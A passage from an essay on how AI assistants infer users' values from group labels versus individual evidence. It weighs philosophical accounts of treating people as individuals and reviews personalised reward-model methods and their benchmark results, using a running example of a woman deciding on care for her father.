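A calculation shows how the definition would work for an assistant. Suppose three-quarters of the woman's community would let duty settle the matter and a quarter would let the father decide. Suppose also that 90% of those who would let the father decide would say that their father's wishes come first, but only 5% of those who go by duty would. If she says this, the chance that she goes by duty drops from 75% to about 14%, so one sentence from her is enough to override the assistant's initial estimate from her group.

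Weaker evidence has less effect. Suppose the assistant knows only that she has been reading about night nurses, and suppose that 40% of people who go by duty do this, compared with 50% of everyone else. The chance that she goes by duty is still 71%. For a woman with the same reading history in a country with the opposite split of opinion, the chance would be 21%. An assistant that gave the two women different advice would fail the label swap, but it would have used all its information correctly and so would satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's definition. His standard is therefore less demanding than individual responsiveness whenever the evidence about a person is weak.

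Much also depends on what information is "reasonably available". An assistant can easily ask her a question, so a reply based on her region alone would usually fall short. But Beeghly notes that availability depends on the practical burdens of getting the information, and that someone else may impose them. Her main case is Dewey's, a Philadelphia lunch counter whose managers told staff in 1965 not to serve troublemakers, which the staff took to mean anyone who looked queer. If an employee would have lost his job for talking to a teenage customer, he arguably had no reasonable access to the facts about that customer. Similarly, if a company forbids its assistant to ask questions because it wants short replies, the assistant could answer based on her region and still count as treating her as an individual, although she would have a fair complaint against the company.

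The definition also gives developers a reason to collect more personal information. Her private messages and her father's medical notes are relevant too, and a company could easily make them available to the assistant. Lippert-Rasmussen's word "reasonably" might exclude them, but only if combined with a further principle about privacy.

Beeghly's deeper objection is that the definition doesn't explain why failing to treat people as individuals wrongs them. Under the definition, someone who ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard also fails to treat the cup as an individual, but nobody thinks she has wronged it.

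### Respecting a person's own choices

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson tries to supply the missing explanation. *Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) argues that the requirement is to respect a particular morally important property that people have and cups lack, not to avoid generalising. *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (Eidelson 2020) identifies that property as autonomy. Having separate bodies can't be what makes people individuals in the sense that matters, since rocks are physically separate too, and we regard conjoined twins as two people. Each twin is an individual because she has a will of her own, including the capacity Frankfurt described to reflect on her desires.

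Beeghly sets out the account's two conditions. First, anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has used her autonomy to shape her life. Second, a judgment about her choices must not belittle her capacity to make them. According to Beeghly, expecting a woman to pick up a baby at a party because most women like babies is compatible with the second condition, since a claim about most women is consistent with her being free to ignore the baby. Expecting her to pick it up on the belief that biology leaves women no choice violates that condition.

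Eidelson discusses a Supreme Court case that raises a problem similar to inferring values from groups. In *Metro Broadcasting v. FCC* (1990), the court upheld a policy that favoured minority-owned businesses in awarding broadcast licences, partly to increase the diversity of what stations broadcast. Justice O'Connor objected that the policy assumed that race determines how people act or think. Eidelson disagrees, arguing that a reasonable prediction about which viewpoints minority owners are likely to broadcast isn't disrespectful in itself, but becomes so when it leads someone to neglect evidence of a person's own choices. He adds that ignoring a group can also lead to mistakes about its members. If bias has distorted some of the indicators on a college application, an admissions officer who disregards race will misjudge the applicant's character.

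On this account, the assistant should give more weight to the woman's decision to give up a job abroad so that her father could keep his house than to a week of tired reading about nurses, because the decision is better evidence of how she has shaped her life. The account also gives the assistant a reason to consider where she lives. In a city with good care homes, "I can't put him in a home" expresses a conviction, but in a district that has none, it may only state a fact. The account is less useful for a woman who has had few chances to choose anything, because she has made few decisions that could serve as evidence.

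Eidelson separates practices that are disrespectful in themselves from those that are disrespectful because people take them that way, such as a rude gesture. An assistant that mentions care at home because of a user's surname may insult her in the second way, even if its guess was reasonable and it would drop the guess at once. He suggests that when a useful practice is disrespectful only by convention, it may be better to change what it means to people than to give it up. An assistant might do that by telling her what it has assumed and inviting her to correct it.

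Critics doubt that autonomy is quite the right notion. Munch and Knudsen point out that wrongly locking somebody up disregards her autonomy without obviously disregarding her individuality. Beeghly imagines a bigot on a bus who passes the protesters outside Dewey's and thinks they are degenerates. He can't get off to learn about their lives, and he believes they chose to live as they do, so he may satisfy both of Eidelson's conditions. She concludes that an appeal to individuality explains only some wrongful stereotyping, and even then depends on more basic objections, such as disrespect. Eidelson can accept much of this, since he already bases his account on respect and doesn't claim that it covers every wrong.

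Munch and Knudsen propose that we should treat people as agents of the right kind. Some groups are agents themselves, because they have something that works like beliefs and intentions, while others are only ways of classifying people. If the woman and her two brothers have agreed on a plan for their father, the three of them can act together, and an assistant that discusses only her own feelings will miss that. Her region, by contrast, has no intentions or views of its own for her to share, though a survey can count how many people there hold a view. This helpfully corrects the idea that groups are always the problem, since she may hold some of her values as a sister.

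### Predictors that people can anticipate

Jorgensen starts from the same legal complaint but doesn't think that the answer is to make decisions more personal. Large databases allow a court to fit a sentence very closely to a defendant's features, and the sentence would still reflect what others like him did. She argues that the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of the law, so that its procedures are justifiable to each person subject to them and not just on average. That permits statistical prediction under three conditions:

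- People must be able to control the feature used as a predictor.
- The authorities must be open about using it, so that people can avoid it on purpose or campaign against it.
- Any extra burden that people can't avoid must bring greater benefits to the same people who bear it.

These conditions exclude age, sex and race, as well as features such as neighbourhood and education, which people may have little real chance of changing. Jorgensen thinks few tools now used in criminal justice would meet the conditions, though some tools for detecting financial fraud might.

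Jorgensen's condition about burdens is the most useful one for an assistant. Suppose an assistant defaults to the majority view in a community like the woman's, so that three-quarters of users get advice that suits them and a quarter don't. On her reasoning, the gain to the three-quarters can't justify the burden on the woman. The woman would need some benefit of her own, such as quick and useful answers to the many other questions on which she is typical. Jorgensen also warns that a reform that helps most people can make matters worse for the rest, because the majority then stops paying attention. An assistant whose defaults please most users will likewise receive few complaints.

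She also suggests that it is reckless to harm someone based on a prediction unless the prediction is *resilient*, meaning that new information would be unlikely to overturn it. A 75% estimate that falls to 14% after one sentence isn't resilient. This lack of resilience hardly matters when an assistant is suggesting a recipe, but it matters a good deal when the question is where an old man will live.

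### The defence of profiling

Kohl and Eisler think much of the hostility to stereotyping is mistaken. They draw on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observed that people rely on statistics about a class whenever they choose an airline by its safety record or hire a graduate for her grades. A well-founded generalisation can produce fewer mistakes overall than judging case by case, because wide discretion allows more error and inconsistency. Kohl and Eisler add that a simple proxy makes decisions easier to understand, and that people can often influence it, as students do by working for better grades. They also see a kind of fairness in applying one rule to everybody, whatever their differences.

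The argument from accuracy applies to an assistant that has no other information about a user. It gives no reason to ignore what she has said, since using her statement makes the guess more accurate. The argument from simplicity applies to grades, but hardly to a class that a language model infers from a user's phrasing, because she can't tell which phrase led it to class her as "family-minded". Hinsch is hopeful that computational profiling will be easier to monitor than human intuition because people program it explicitly, but developers don't program such inferences one by one. The argument from fairness is weakest here, because an examination needs one standard for all its candidates, whereas the woman's neighbour loses nothing if the two of them get different advice.

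Kohl and Eisler do object to profiles that lack a sound statistical basis and to proxies for groups that have suffered long-standing disadvantage, and they worry that profiling gives companies power over the choices people see. They also distinguish groups whose members all share an attribute from groups whose members only tend to. Everyone on a university's staff has a contract with it, but people at high risk of heart disease do not all have the same risk factors. Groups based on values are nearly always of the second kind. Kohl and Eisler describe a temptation to fill gaps in what is known about a person with the group's other attributes, and then to treat those likely attributes as established.

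### Advice compared with punishment and hiring

Philosophers developed most of these accounts for decisions that one party imposes on another. Jorgensen says her reading of the right is specific to criminal law, although she allows that a similar moral claim may hold in informal dealings between people. Unlike a prisoner serving a sentence, the woman can ignore bad advice, so each mistake usually matters less. But one assistant may advise millions of people, in which case Hinsch's point about scale applies.

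Another difference is that police and courts should presume a citizen is law-abiding until her own conduct shows otherwise, but no such default exists for values. An assistant that assumes nothing about a user's view of filial duty must still decide what to mention first, and leaving duty out would favour one side as much as leading with it.

The condition about control also means something different here. It protects citizens by letting them avoid whatever would bring them under suspicion, but the woman shouldn't have to disguise her dialect to get sensible advice about her father. She needs control over the conclusion, which she can have if the assistant accepts her correction.

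Secrecy is also harder to defend when an assistant gives advice. Officials sometimes keep predictors secret so that people can't manipulate them. Jorgensen replies that manipulation is a problem only when people can easily change the predictor without changing what it is meant to detect. A user who edits her profile to get advice that fits her values is giving the assistant the information it was trying to infer. Developers may still have reason to hide the signals they use to detect a dangerous request, but that doesn't justify hiding what an assistant assumes about someone's family.

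A person's own word has more authority in advice than in hiring. An employer wants to know how well an applicant will do the job, and can't simply take her word for it, since other candidates want the same post. Advice to the woman should be judged by her own values, and nobody loses a place if the assistant believes what she says about them. She can decide how much her father's independence matters to her, but her word doesn't settle whether he is safe on the stairs.

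### Wrong, inattentive or closed to correction

Users who say that an assistant has stereotyped them may mean that it was wrong about them, that it ignored their evidence, or that it gave them no way to correct it. These failures can occur separately, as four versions of the care-home assistant show.

| What the assistant does | Right about her? | Uses her evidence? | Open to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
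| Answers a one-line question from her region, states its assumption, and guesses wrongly | No | She has given none | Yes |
| Ignores her statement and any correction, assumes that she wants her father at home, and happens to be right | Yes | No | No |
| Infers from her earlier conversations that his wishes matter most to her, but hides the inference and won't change it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overlooks her statement in a long message, but changes its advice when she repeats it | No | Not at first | Yes |

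Guessing wrong about her doesn't necessarily treat her unjustly. Any method that works from limited evidence will sometimes make mistakes. The lost child, for example, might have asked a customer who happened to be wearing a uniform. The failure that Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson describe is disregarding what she has said, which is a failure even if the advice turns out to suit her.

The accounts that focus on evidence apply less well to the third assistant, which listened carefully and reached the right conclusion. Jorgensen's demand for openness fits it better. So does an argument she reports from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, that people need explanations from the state because they can't otherwise hold it to account. These explanations have to be intelligible and bear some relation to how the decision was made. If the assistant gave the woman a plausible reason unconnected with its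 real inference, she would argue against the wrong assumption. If a year of nursing then changed her mind, the assistant would keep giving her advice that was no longer right.

Correcting a profile also takes work. A user who shares her community's views seldom needs to do it, while the woman may have to explain herself each time she asks about her father, her brothers or her job. If the assistant doesn't save corrections, the people its defaults fit worst have to keep repeating that work, and by Jorgensen's standard the assistant has to give them something in return.

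## How personalisation methods infer a user

The way an assistant represents a user partly determines how easily she can correct it. Some methods store only which cluster of users she belongs to. Others store a few weights specific to her, or a plain-language paragraph about her. Most of these methods extend the formula for a shared reward model.

### What a shared reward model learns when people disagree

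The *Bradley-Terry model* turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

If one person had made all the choices, with occasional mistakes, the scores would describe that person's preferences. In practice many people make the choices, and training ignores who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information *hidden context*. They prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives.

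Suppose contractors compare three replies to the woman's question: "keep him at home", "ask him what he wants" and "look at care homes". Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40% rank "ask him" first, "look at care homes" second and "keep him at home" last. "Keep him at home" has a Borda count of 0.6, since 60% prefer it to each of the others. "Ask him" has 0.7, since 40% prefer it to "keep him at home" and everyone prefers it to "look at care homes". So the shared model ranks "ask him" first, even though most contractors prefer "keep him at home". If the developers had left out the reply about care homes, "keep him at home" would have come first. The same woman therefore gets the advice that suits her in one case but not in the other.

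The majority could also make "keep him at home" win by pretending to like "ask him" least, which would lower the Borda count of "ask him" to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose judgments train a reward model have an incentive to misreport them in this way.

One example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves most users a little time but seriously disadvantages a few. A model that maximised the average benefit would keep mentioning it. But no method that learns only from users' comparisons of responses can always recover the average benefit, because a comparison doesn't record how much the choice mattered to the person. Giving less weight to extreme preferences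 can also be useful, since it limits the influence of a small group with dangerous ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on data in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when it learned from the helpfulness judgments alone, 77% with the harmlessness judgments alone, and only 53% with both sets mixed together. The drop revealed a disagreement that nobody had labelled. An assistant could use this method to detect that people disagree about a question, but not to infer which side its user is on.

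### Assigning her to a cluster

The smallest step beyond one shared model is to train several and give each user one of them. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* uses an algorithm that Park and colleagues proposed in 2024. It learns *K* reward models and assigns user *i* to the one that makes her recorded choices most probable:

cluster(*i*) = the *k* that maximises Σ log P*ₖ*(each of her choices).

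The study tested two clusters on data from 21 workers who had chosen between summaries of Reddit posts. The shared model identified the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two cluster models did so 53.2% and 52.7% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so none of the models had learned much. The study doesn't compare its clusters with random ones, so the gain of about one percentage point is weak evidence for clustering.

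Even a far more accurate version would give the woman the same scores as everyone else in her cluster, because her choices only determine which cluster she joins. The system therefore fails the same-class check by design. Correcting it can help her only by moving her to another cluster, and the system would then assign her that cluster's preferences about everything else.

*P-GenRM* (2026) clusters descriptions of users' preferences into prototypes, then uses a prototype to set the weight of each item in a user's own history. That history therefore affects the user's scores directly, though the user's cluster still influences which parts of it matter.

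### Mixing several types

A mixture model doesn't have to choose one cluster. It gives a user a probability of belonging to each type and averages their predictions:

P(choice) = Σ P(class | data) × P(choice | class).

Suppose there are two types of people. The first type chooses advice that leads with duty 80% of the time, and the second chooses it 30% of the time. If the system gives the woman a 70% chance of being the first type, it predicts that she will choose such advice with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

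The prediction changes quickly at first, falling to 0.50 after she rejects duty-first advice once, 0.38 after a second rejection and about 0.302 after a fifth. But it can never fall below 0.3, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. If her own rate is 0.05, the system will keep predicting that she chooses duty-first advice six times as often as she does. Even someone of the second type would reject it twenty times in a row only about once in 1,250 times. Such a run is good evidence that neither type fits her, but the formula doesn't allow for that possibility.

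Developers could add a third type with a rate of 0.05. However, they usually find types by looking for patterns that many people share, so they are least likely to add one for the people whom the existing types fit worst.

PAL, a method by Chen and colleagues, similarly describes each user by her weights on a small set of preference prototypes. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compared personalised reward models and ran PAL in its default configuration, which has only two prototypes.

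### Personal weights on shared scores

*Low-rank factorisation* gives each user some numbers of her own. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write the score that user *u* would give an answer as

*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) = *w*ᵤ₁φ₁(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*ᵤ*ₖ*φ*ₖ*(*x*, *y*).

Each φ is a base score that all users share, such as one for conciseness or formality, and each user has their own weights *w*. "Low-rank" means a few weights describe each person. If one base score measured respect for a parent's wishes, the woman could have most of her weight on it. But training finds the base scores that best explain everybody's choices, so a value that few people act on may not get its own score.

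LoRe, a method by Bose and colleagues (2025), requires the weights on its base scores to be zero or more and to add up to one. A user's score is then an average of the base scores, which limits it in the same way as a mixture. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) removed the restriction and compared the two methods on artificial users whose preferences they had set. With one base score, LoRe was right 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing, because it could not represent someone who dislikes what others like. The unrestricted method reached 89.0% by giving such users a negative weight. LoRe caught up once it had two base scores, since one could be the opposite of the other.

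Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, also splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

*w*ᵤ = *w̄* + δᵤ.

Training penalises large deviations from the shared weights, so the weights for a user with little data stay close to the shared ones, as in other shrinkage models. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same structure to learn people's tastes in generated images.

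### How much evidence it takes to override the class

Shrinkage has no floor, but it can be slow. Suppose again that people in the woman's class choose duty-first advice 80% of the time on average. A system can express this starting belief as a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of earlier choices. Beta(8, 2) treats her as if she had already made ten choices, eight of them for duty. After *n* rejections in a row, the estimate is

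8 / (10 + *n*).

It falls below 0.5 after 7 rejections and below the mixture's limit of 0.3 after 17, and it would continue towards zero.

A Beta(80, 20) prior has the same average but carries as much weight as a hundred of her own choices. After *n* rejections the estimate is 80 / (100 + *n*), so it takes 61 rejections to bring it below 0.5.

The two systems use the same class average and the same record of choices, but different assumptions about how much members of the class vary. Under Beta(8, 2), individual rates have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a member with a rate of 0.6 would be unremarkable. Under Beta(80, 20), the standard deviation is about 0.04, and such a member would be extremely rare. The second system therefore treats the woman's first few rejections as chance.

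Developers can check this assumption against data. In the European survey on care for parents, about 79% of the variance was within countries, which suggests that a country label should have little influence on predictions about that subject. But with only one answer per person, developers can't separate lasting differences between people from careless answering, so they need repeated answers from the same people to set the strength of the prior properly. A prior that suits one subject may also be wrong for another, since people in the same country may agree about table manners but disagree about care homes.

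The example also assumes that she faces the same kind of choice repeatedly. She would not decide 61 times whether to move her father into a care home, so a system would have to combine her choices about other matters. It would need other people's data to determine which of those choices are relevant.

### Does the personal part help on real data?

Eldagla and colleagues measured what the personal deviations added by setting them all to zero after training. They used human judgments from PRISM, whose participants came from 75 countries and discussed value-laden topics with chatbots, and from Community Alignment, a study in five countries. For 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. It also made no reliable difference for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. When the method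 learned deviations for new users from five comparisons each, its predictions were 1.2 points worse than if it had treated them as average.

A method that can't detect individual preferences would give the same result, so the team tested this one by altering the PRISM data to give two groups of users opposite preferences on one dimension. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method can detect strong individual differences of the kind it is designed to find. The team accepts that it may miss differences that are weaker or take another form. The method also relies on one existing reward model's internal representations of each answer. If those representations barely distinguish an answer that defers to the father from one that simply sounds considerate, no set of weights will recover the difference.

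The same team found a formatting error in LoRe's published code. The code formatted each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected answer as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from its punctuation. After the team corrected this, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%. LoRe's developers indicated in correspondence that the error had affected their published figures.

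### Learning a starting point

With little data, the choice of starting weights matters a good deal. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train the starting point itself, an approach known as *meta-learning*. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, has two loops:

1. The inner loop begins with shared weights *w*₀ and adjusts them slightly to fit a few of one user's choices.
2. The outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the rest of her choices, then changes *w*₀ and the base scores so that the next adjustment will work better.

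A new user's weights are then *w*ᵤ = *w*₀ − α∇*L*ᵤ(*w*₀), where *L*ᵤ measures how badly the current weights predict her choices and α sets the size of the adjustment. If α is small and the system takes only one step, her weights stay near *w*₀ whatever she has chosen. Taking fewer or smaller steps therefore has much the same effect as using a stronger prior in the Beta example.

The outer loop also gives more weight to users whom the model still predicts badly after adjusting. Otherwise training would favour a starting point that suits the majority.

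To deal with scarce data, Lee and colleagues represent each user as a range of possible positions, which narrows as she makes more choices, and train the model to rely less on uncertain estimates. How much the range narrows depends on how informative each choice looks by itself, so two contradictory choices narrow it as much as two consistent ones. But contradictory choices tend to place her between several base scores, which spreads out her weights and makes the model more cautious. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than earlier methods on three benchmarks.

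### Describing her in the prompt

Developers can also describe the user in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. A sentence such as "her father's wishes come first" needs no matching type or base score, so this approach can accommodate the widest range of individual values. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations can add its notes to the prompt in the same way, although those notes may misrepresent what the user said.

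The description may come from the user herself or from her past choices. In SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reasons about a user's earlier preferences and writes a persona for her. But the reason for a choice is rarely clear from the choice itself. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks what to eat and prefers the reply "Pizza!" to "Go eat steak". She may want a vegetarian meal, or she may like enthusiasm or short answers.

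Balepur and colleagues used this ambiguity to train models. For each pair of answers in existing datasets, a language model described one kind of person who would prefer the popular answer and another who would prefer the rejected one. To limit stereotyping, the descriptions covered needs and interests and left out attributes such as race. Three doctoral students rated both sets of descriptions as plausible, but thought those written for the rejected answers applied to fewer people. The team then trained a smaller model to write answers that suit a given description.

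Ordinary training had not taught the model to do this reliably. In one case, it told a user to hire a bartender even though his persona said he was sober. Eight people wrote 144 personas and judged that the new model's answers suited their stated needs better. This is encouraging for the woman, because it suggests that a model can learn to follow unusual values once somebody has stated them. But the study doesn't show that a model can infer an actual person's values from her choices, since its inferred personas describe people who *might* have made a given choice.

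VPL (Poddar et al., 2024) gives the model a list of numbers computed from the user's past choices instead of a written description of them. The numbers may capture patterns that are hard to put into words, but the user can't read or edit them.

### How well current methods predict

Cai and colleagues compared several of these methods on two datasets. The PRISM data covered 1,287 users with about six dialogues each, and the Reddit TLDR data covered 40 annotators who had judged thousands of summaries. For the results below, they trained on 150 comparisons from each annotator in one half and gave the methods 50 from each annotator in the other half. The figures are averages over 20 random splits.

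| Method | What represents the user | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | Nothing | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| PAL | Weights on prototypes | 61.5% | 66.5% |
| LoRe | Weights on base scores | 63.0% | 68.6% |
| VPL | Numbers computed from her choices | 64.3% | 67.8% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | Written persona | 64.4% | 68.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Weights adjusted from a learned start | 64.9% | 69.3% |

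On PRISM, none of the earlier personalised methods beat the shared model, which uses no information about the user. Meta Reward Modeling beat it by half a percentage point, or one extra correct prediction in 200. It reached 65.3% with newer representations of the answers, but the other methods in the comparison did not use them. On Reddit TLDR, it beat the shared model by 1.2 percentage points. The Reddit TLDR judgements are about what makes a good summary, so they are little evidence of people's values.

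Accuracy also varies widely between users. For the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, Meta Reward Modeling was right only about 38% of the time, and the other methods did worse. Part of this is chance, since if every user had a true accuracy of 65% and 15 test comparisons, the bottom tenth would still score only about 43%. The rest may reflect users whose preferences run against the majority's, because a model that had learned nothing about a user should be right half the time.

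Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), but they need careful reading. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, with criteria for what that user wanted from an answer. A language model wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them, and reward models had to identify the answer written to meet them. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, achieved by Gemini 3 Flash on questions about lifestyle and personal development.

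By default, the models received no information about the user. Their scores therefore measure how often a general sense of quality happens to match one person's criteria. Human raters also gave the rejected answers slightly lower marks for accuracy and usefulness, which gave the models some help in identifying the preferred answers.

Adding the user's history made general reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model to turn this history into a list of likely criteria, which restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. In reward models they had fine-tuned for the purpose, the history improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with a larger base model but often reduced it with a smaller one.

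### What scarce data implies

Six choices reveal very little about a person. Someone who is equally likely to choose either of two kinds of advice will pick the same one at least five times out of six in about 22% of cases, and may appear to strongly prefer it. A system that relied on so few choices would make many mistakes, so predictions close to the average are often the most accurate. Developers who judge methods by predictive accuracy will then favour ones that barely respond to the individual.

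Many real users provide no labelled comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* notes that PAL, VPL, LoRe and similar methods need these from each person they serve. In two of the paper's three benchmark families, each user had a history but no such labels.

More comparisons may not be enough, since Eldagla and colleagues found no gain even for people with 250. Those people chose between whole answers that differed in length, tone and accuracy, among other things. Someone may prefer an answer mainly because it is clearer and only incidentally because it respects her father's wishes. A hundred such choices could reveal less about her values than her answer to one direct question about them.

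### Asking her

Cai and colleagues suggest, as future work, that models could ask users questions to resolve ambiguity and so need fewer examples. This is *active elicitation*, in which the system chooses what to ask instead of waiting for evidence.

Under the invented figures from the earlier example of the woman, an assistant that always assumes duty matters most to the user would be right 75% of the time. Asking each user what matters most and following their answers would raise that to about 94%.

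Knowing that she has read about night nurses, by contrast, doesn't improve its accuracy, because duty remains the best guess either way. About 13 independent signs this weak would match the effect of her statement.

A question also takes up the user's time. In this example, asking prevents a wrong assumption in about 19% of cases, so it is worthwhile if a wrong assumption would be more than about five times as bad for her as the interruption. A wrong assumption would easily be that bad when she is making a decision about her father's home, but probably not when she wants a dinner recipe.

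The most useful question is one that people with different values answer differently, and whose answer would change the advice. "Does your father's safety matter to you?" is a poor choice because nearly everyone would say yes. "If he wanted to stay but you thought he would be safer in a care home, what would you do?" is much better. A model that predicts a spread of scores could help find such questions by showing where people disagree. Asking the user to choose between two finished replies is less informative, since she may choose for reasons of style. An open question lets her give a reason the developers hadn't thought of, though its wording can still influence her answer.

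Ma and colleagues provide a rough upper limit on how much asking users what they want could help. When they gave Gemini 3 Flash each user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. That overstates the likely benefit of asking, because the preferred answers had been written to meet those criteria, and few people could list everything they want before seeing an answer. The criteria also tend to concern what an answer should cover more than what its reader values.

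How much her answer helps also depends on the personalisation method. If she says that she almost never wants duty-first advice, the two-type mixture can only assign a higher probability to her being the second type, and it will still predict 0.3. A factorised model has to translate her sentence into weights on base scores, which may not include the value she named. A model given her sentence in the prompt avoids both problems if it has been trained to give her words more weight than its usual answer.

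## Experiments that predict a person's answers from group labels or from her own record

Asking a user what matters to her helps only if the system can apply her answer to questions she hasn't been asked. Researchers can test this with existing surveys by hiding some of a respondent's answers and having a system predict them from her demographic labels, her other answers, or both.

### What a person's own statements add

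Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned the World Values Survey into a dataset called IndieValueCatalog. It describes more than 93,000 respondents in short statements such as "I feel very secure these days". Each person has about 242 statements on values, plus demographic statements drawn from 31 further questions. The finer version of the dataset keeps the survey's answer options separate, while the coarse version merges options that lean the same way, so that agreeing and agreeing strongly count as one answer.

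In the main experiment, a model read some of one person's statements and then picked her answers to 39 other questions across 13 subjects. Jiang and colleagues did this for 800 people, with three sets of hidden questions. They also tried simple statistical methods that look up how other respondents answered.

| Prediction method | Coarse answers | Finer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4% | 27.9% |
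| GPT-4o, no information about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, her demographic details | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of her statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Answer of the one most similar respondent | 69.8% | 53.5% |
| Most common answer in a cluster of similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for this task, 200 of her statements | 74.7% | 60.6% |

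With 50 statements, GPT-4o scored 60.6% on the coarse answers, almost the same as with demographic details. Another 150 statements raised its score by three percentage points. Adding demographic details to the statements made no statistically significant difference. Because GPT-4o dates from 2024, the table is better evidence of how useful each kind of information is than of what current models can do.

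On the finer answers, GPT-4o did better with demographics than with 200 of a person's statements. The statements were at least as informative as the demographics, since the cluster method reached 59.5% using her statements and no demographics. GPT-4o failed to use that information, and the prompt may be partly to blame, since Jiang and colleagues tried only one.

For a fairer comparison, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, separately on each kind of evidence. On coarse answers, the version trained on demographic descriptions scored 67.4% when tested with them, and the version trained on people's own statements scored 73.5% when tested with those. Giving every respondent the most common answer would have scored 65.0%, so demographics added about 2.5 points and statements about 8.5. This is good evidence that a person's record contains more about her values than her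 labels do. The comparison still isn't quite even, because 200 statements are much more material than 31 demographic details. Few users will ever give an assistant that many statements.

Statements also helped with some subjects far more than others. GPT-4o's accuracy on religious values rose from 37.2% with no information to 72.8% with 200 statements, and its accuracy on trust rose from 53.9% to 71.8%. On economic values it stayed at about 58%. Because the hidden questions came from all 13 subjects, the model had usually seen the person's answers to closely related ones. A model can easily predict, for example, that someone who prays every day probably believes in God. The results are therefore weaker evidence that a model can predict a person's answers on a subject she has never mentioned.

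### Why similar people predict so well

The cluster method is simple enough to do by hand with a small survey:

1. Compare the person's 200 visible answers with those of every other respondent, and count the matches.
2. Take the group of respondents with the most matches.
3. Predict that she will give the most common answer in that group to each hidden question.

This method uses a person's own answers to choose her cluster, so the cluster is quite unlike a demographic group. It can include people of any age or country, and two sisters could end up in different clusters. The method can build a different cluster for each person, whereas the mixture models described earlier divide everybody among a few fixed types.

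This method predicts well partly because people who share some values tend to share others, as in the example of prayer. Unlike GPT-4o, it can also draw on the answers of about 92,000 people who have already answered the hidden question. When Jiang and colleagues cut this pool to 1,600 people, accuracy on coarse answers fell from 73.7% to 70.4%. Averaging over several similar respondents also helps, because even someone who agrees with her on nearly everything will have a few odd opinions or careless answers. The single most similar respondent predicted only 69.8% of answers.

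The trained model, given 1,600 training examples for each question, did slightly better than the cluster method, but it too had learned from other people's answers. Training only on people from her part of the world didn't help. A model trained on respondents from all continents matched or beat the models trained on a single continent, wherever the test respondents lived. The North American model was even the best single-continent model for South Americans. The predictions apparently depend on how people's values relate to one another, and many of those relations hold across regions.

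The cluster method still does not respond to the individual. Suppose the woman with the care-home question has 200 statements on record and adds that her father's wishes come first. The new statement changes her number of matches with any other respondent by at most one, so her cluster and the prediction will hardly change. The method counts every statement equally, so it cannot give more weight to the one that would decide the matter for her.

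### Newer models and demographic labels

Recent work suggests that predicting individuals from labels is still difficult, even with better language models. *General Decision Models* (2026) had several systems predict 277,500 individual survey answers from the respondents' demographic profiles. The best, a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that reasons before answering, was right 40.4% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-4o's 60.3%, because the questions and answer options differ.

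*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a simple statistical method, a demographic lookup. On an American survey, the lookup was right 58.9% of the time, and the best language model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the models scored 13.9 to 21.8 points below the lookup when they had to give a single answer.

*Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) compared people within each country, measuring how closely their answers followed their age, gender, education, income and position on a left-right scale. For the median question the correlation was 0.21, so all five together explained about 4% of the variation. A Qwen model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.027 with people's answers, and on 11 of the 42 questions they were negatively correlated. One of the 11 was how people felt about their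 household income, which their actual income and the other four characteristics predicted fairly well.

So labels contain a little information about individuals, but language models not trained for this task fail to use most of it. GPT-4o also failed to use much of the information in people's statements, so we can learn little from experiments with such models about whether labels or statements are better evidence.

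### Turning a record into a value profile

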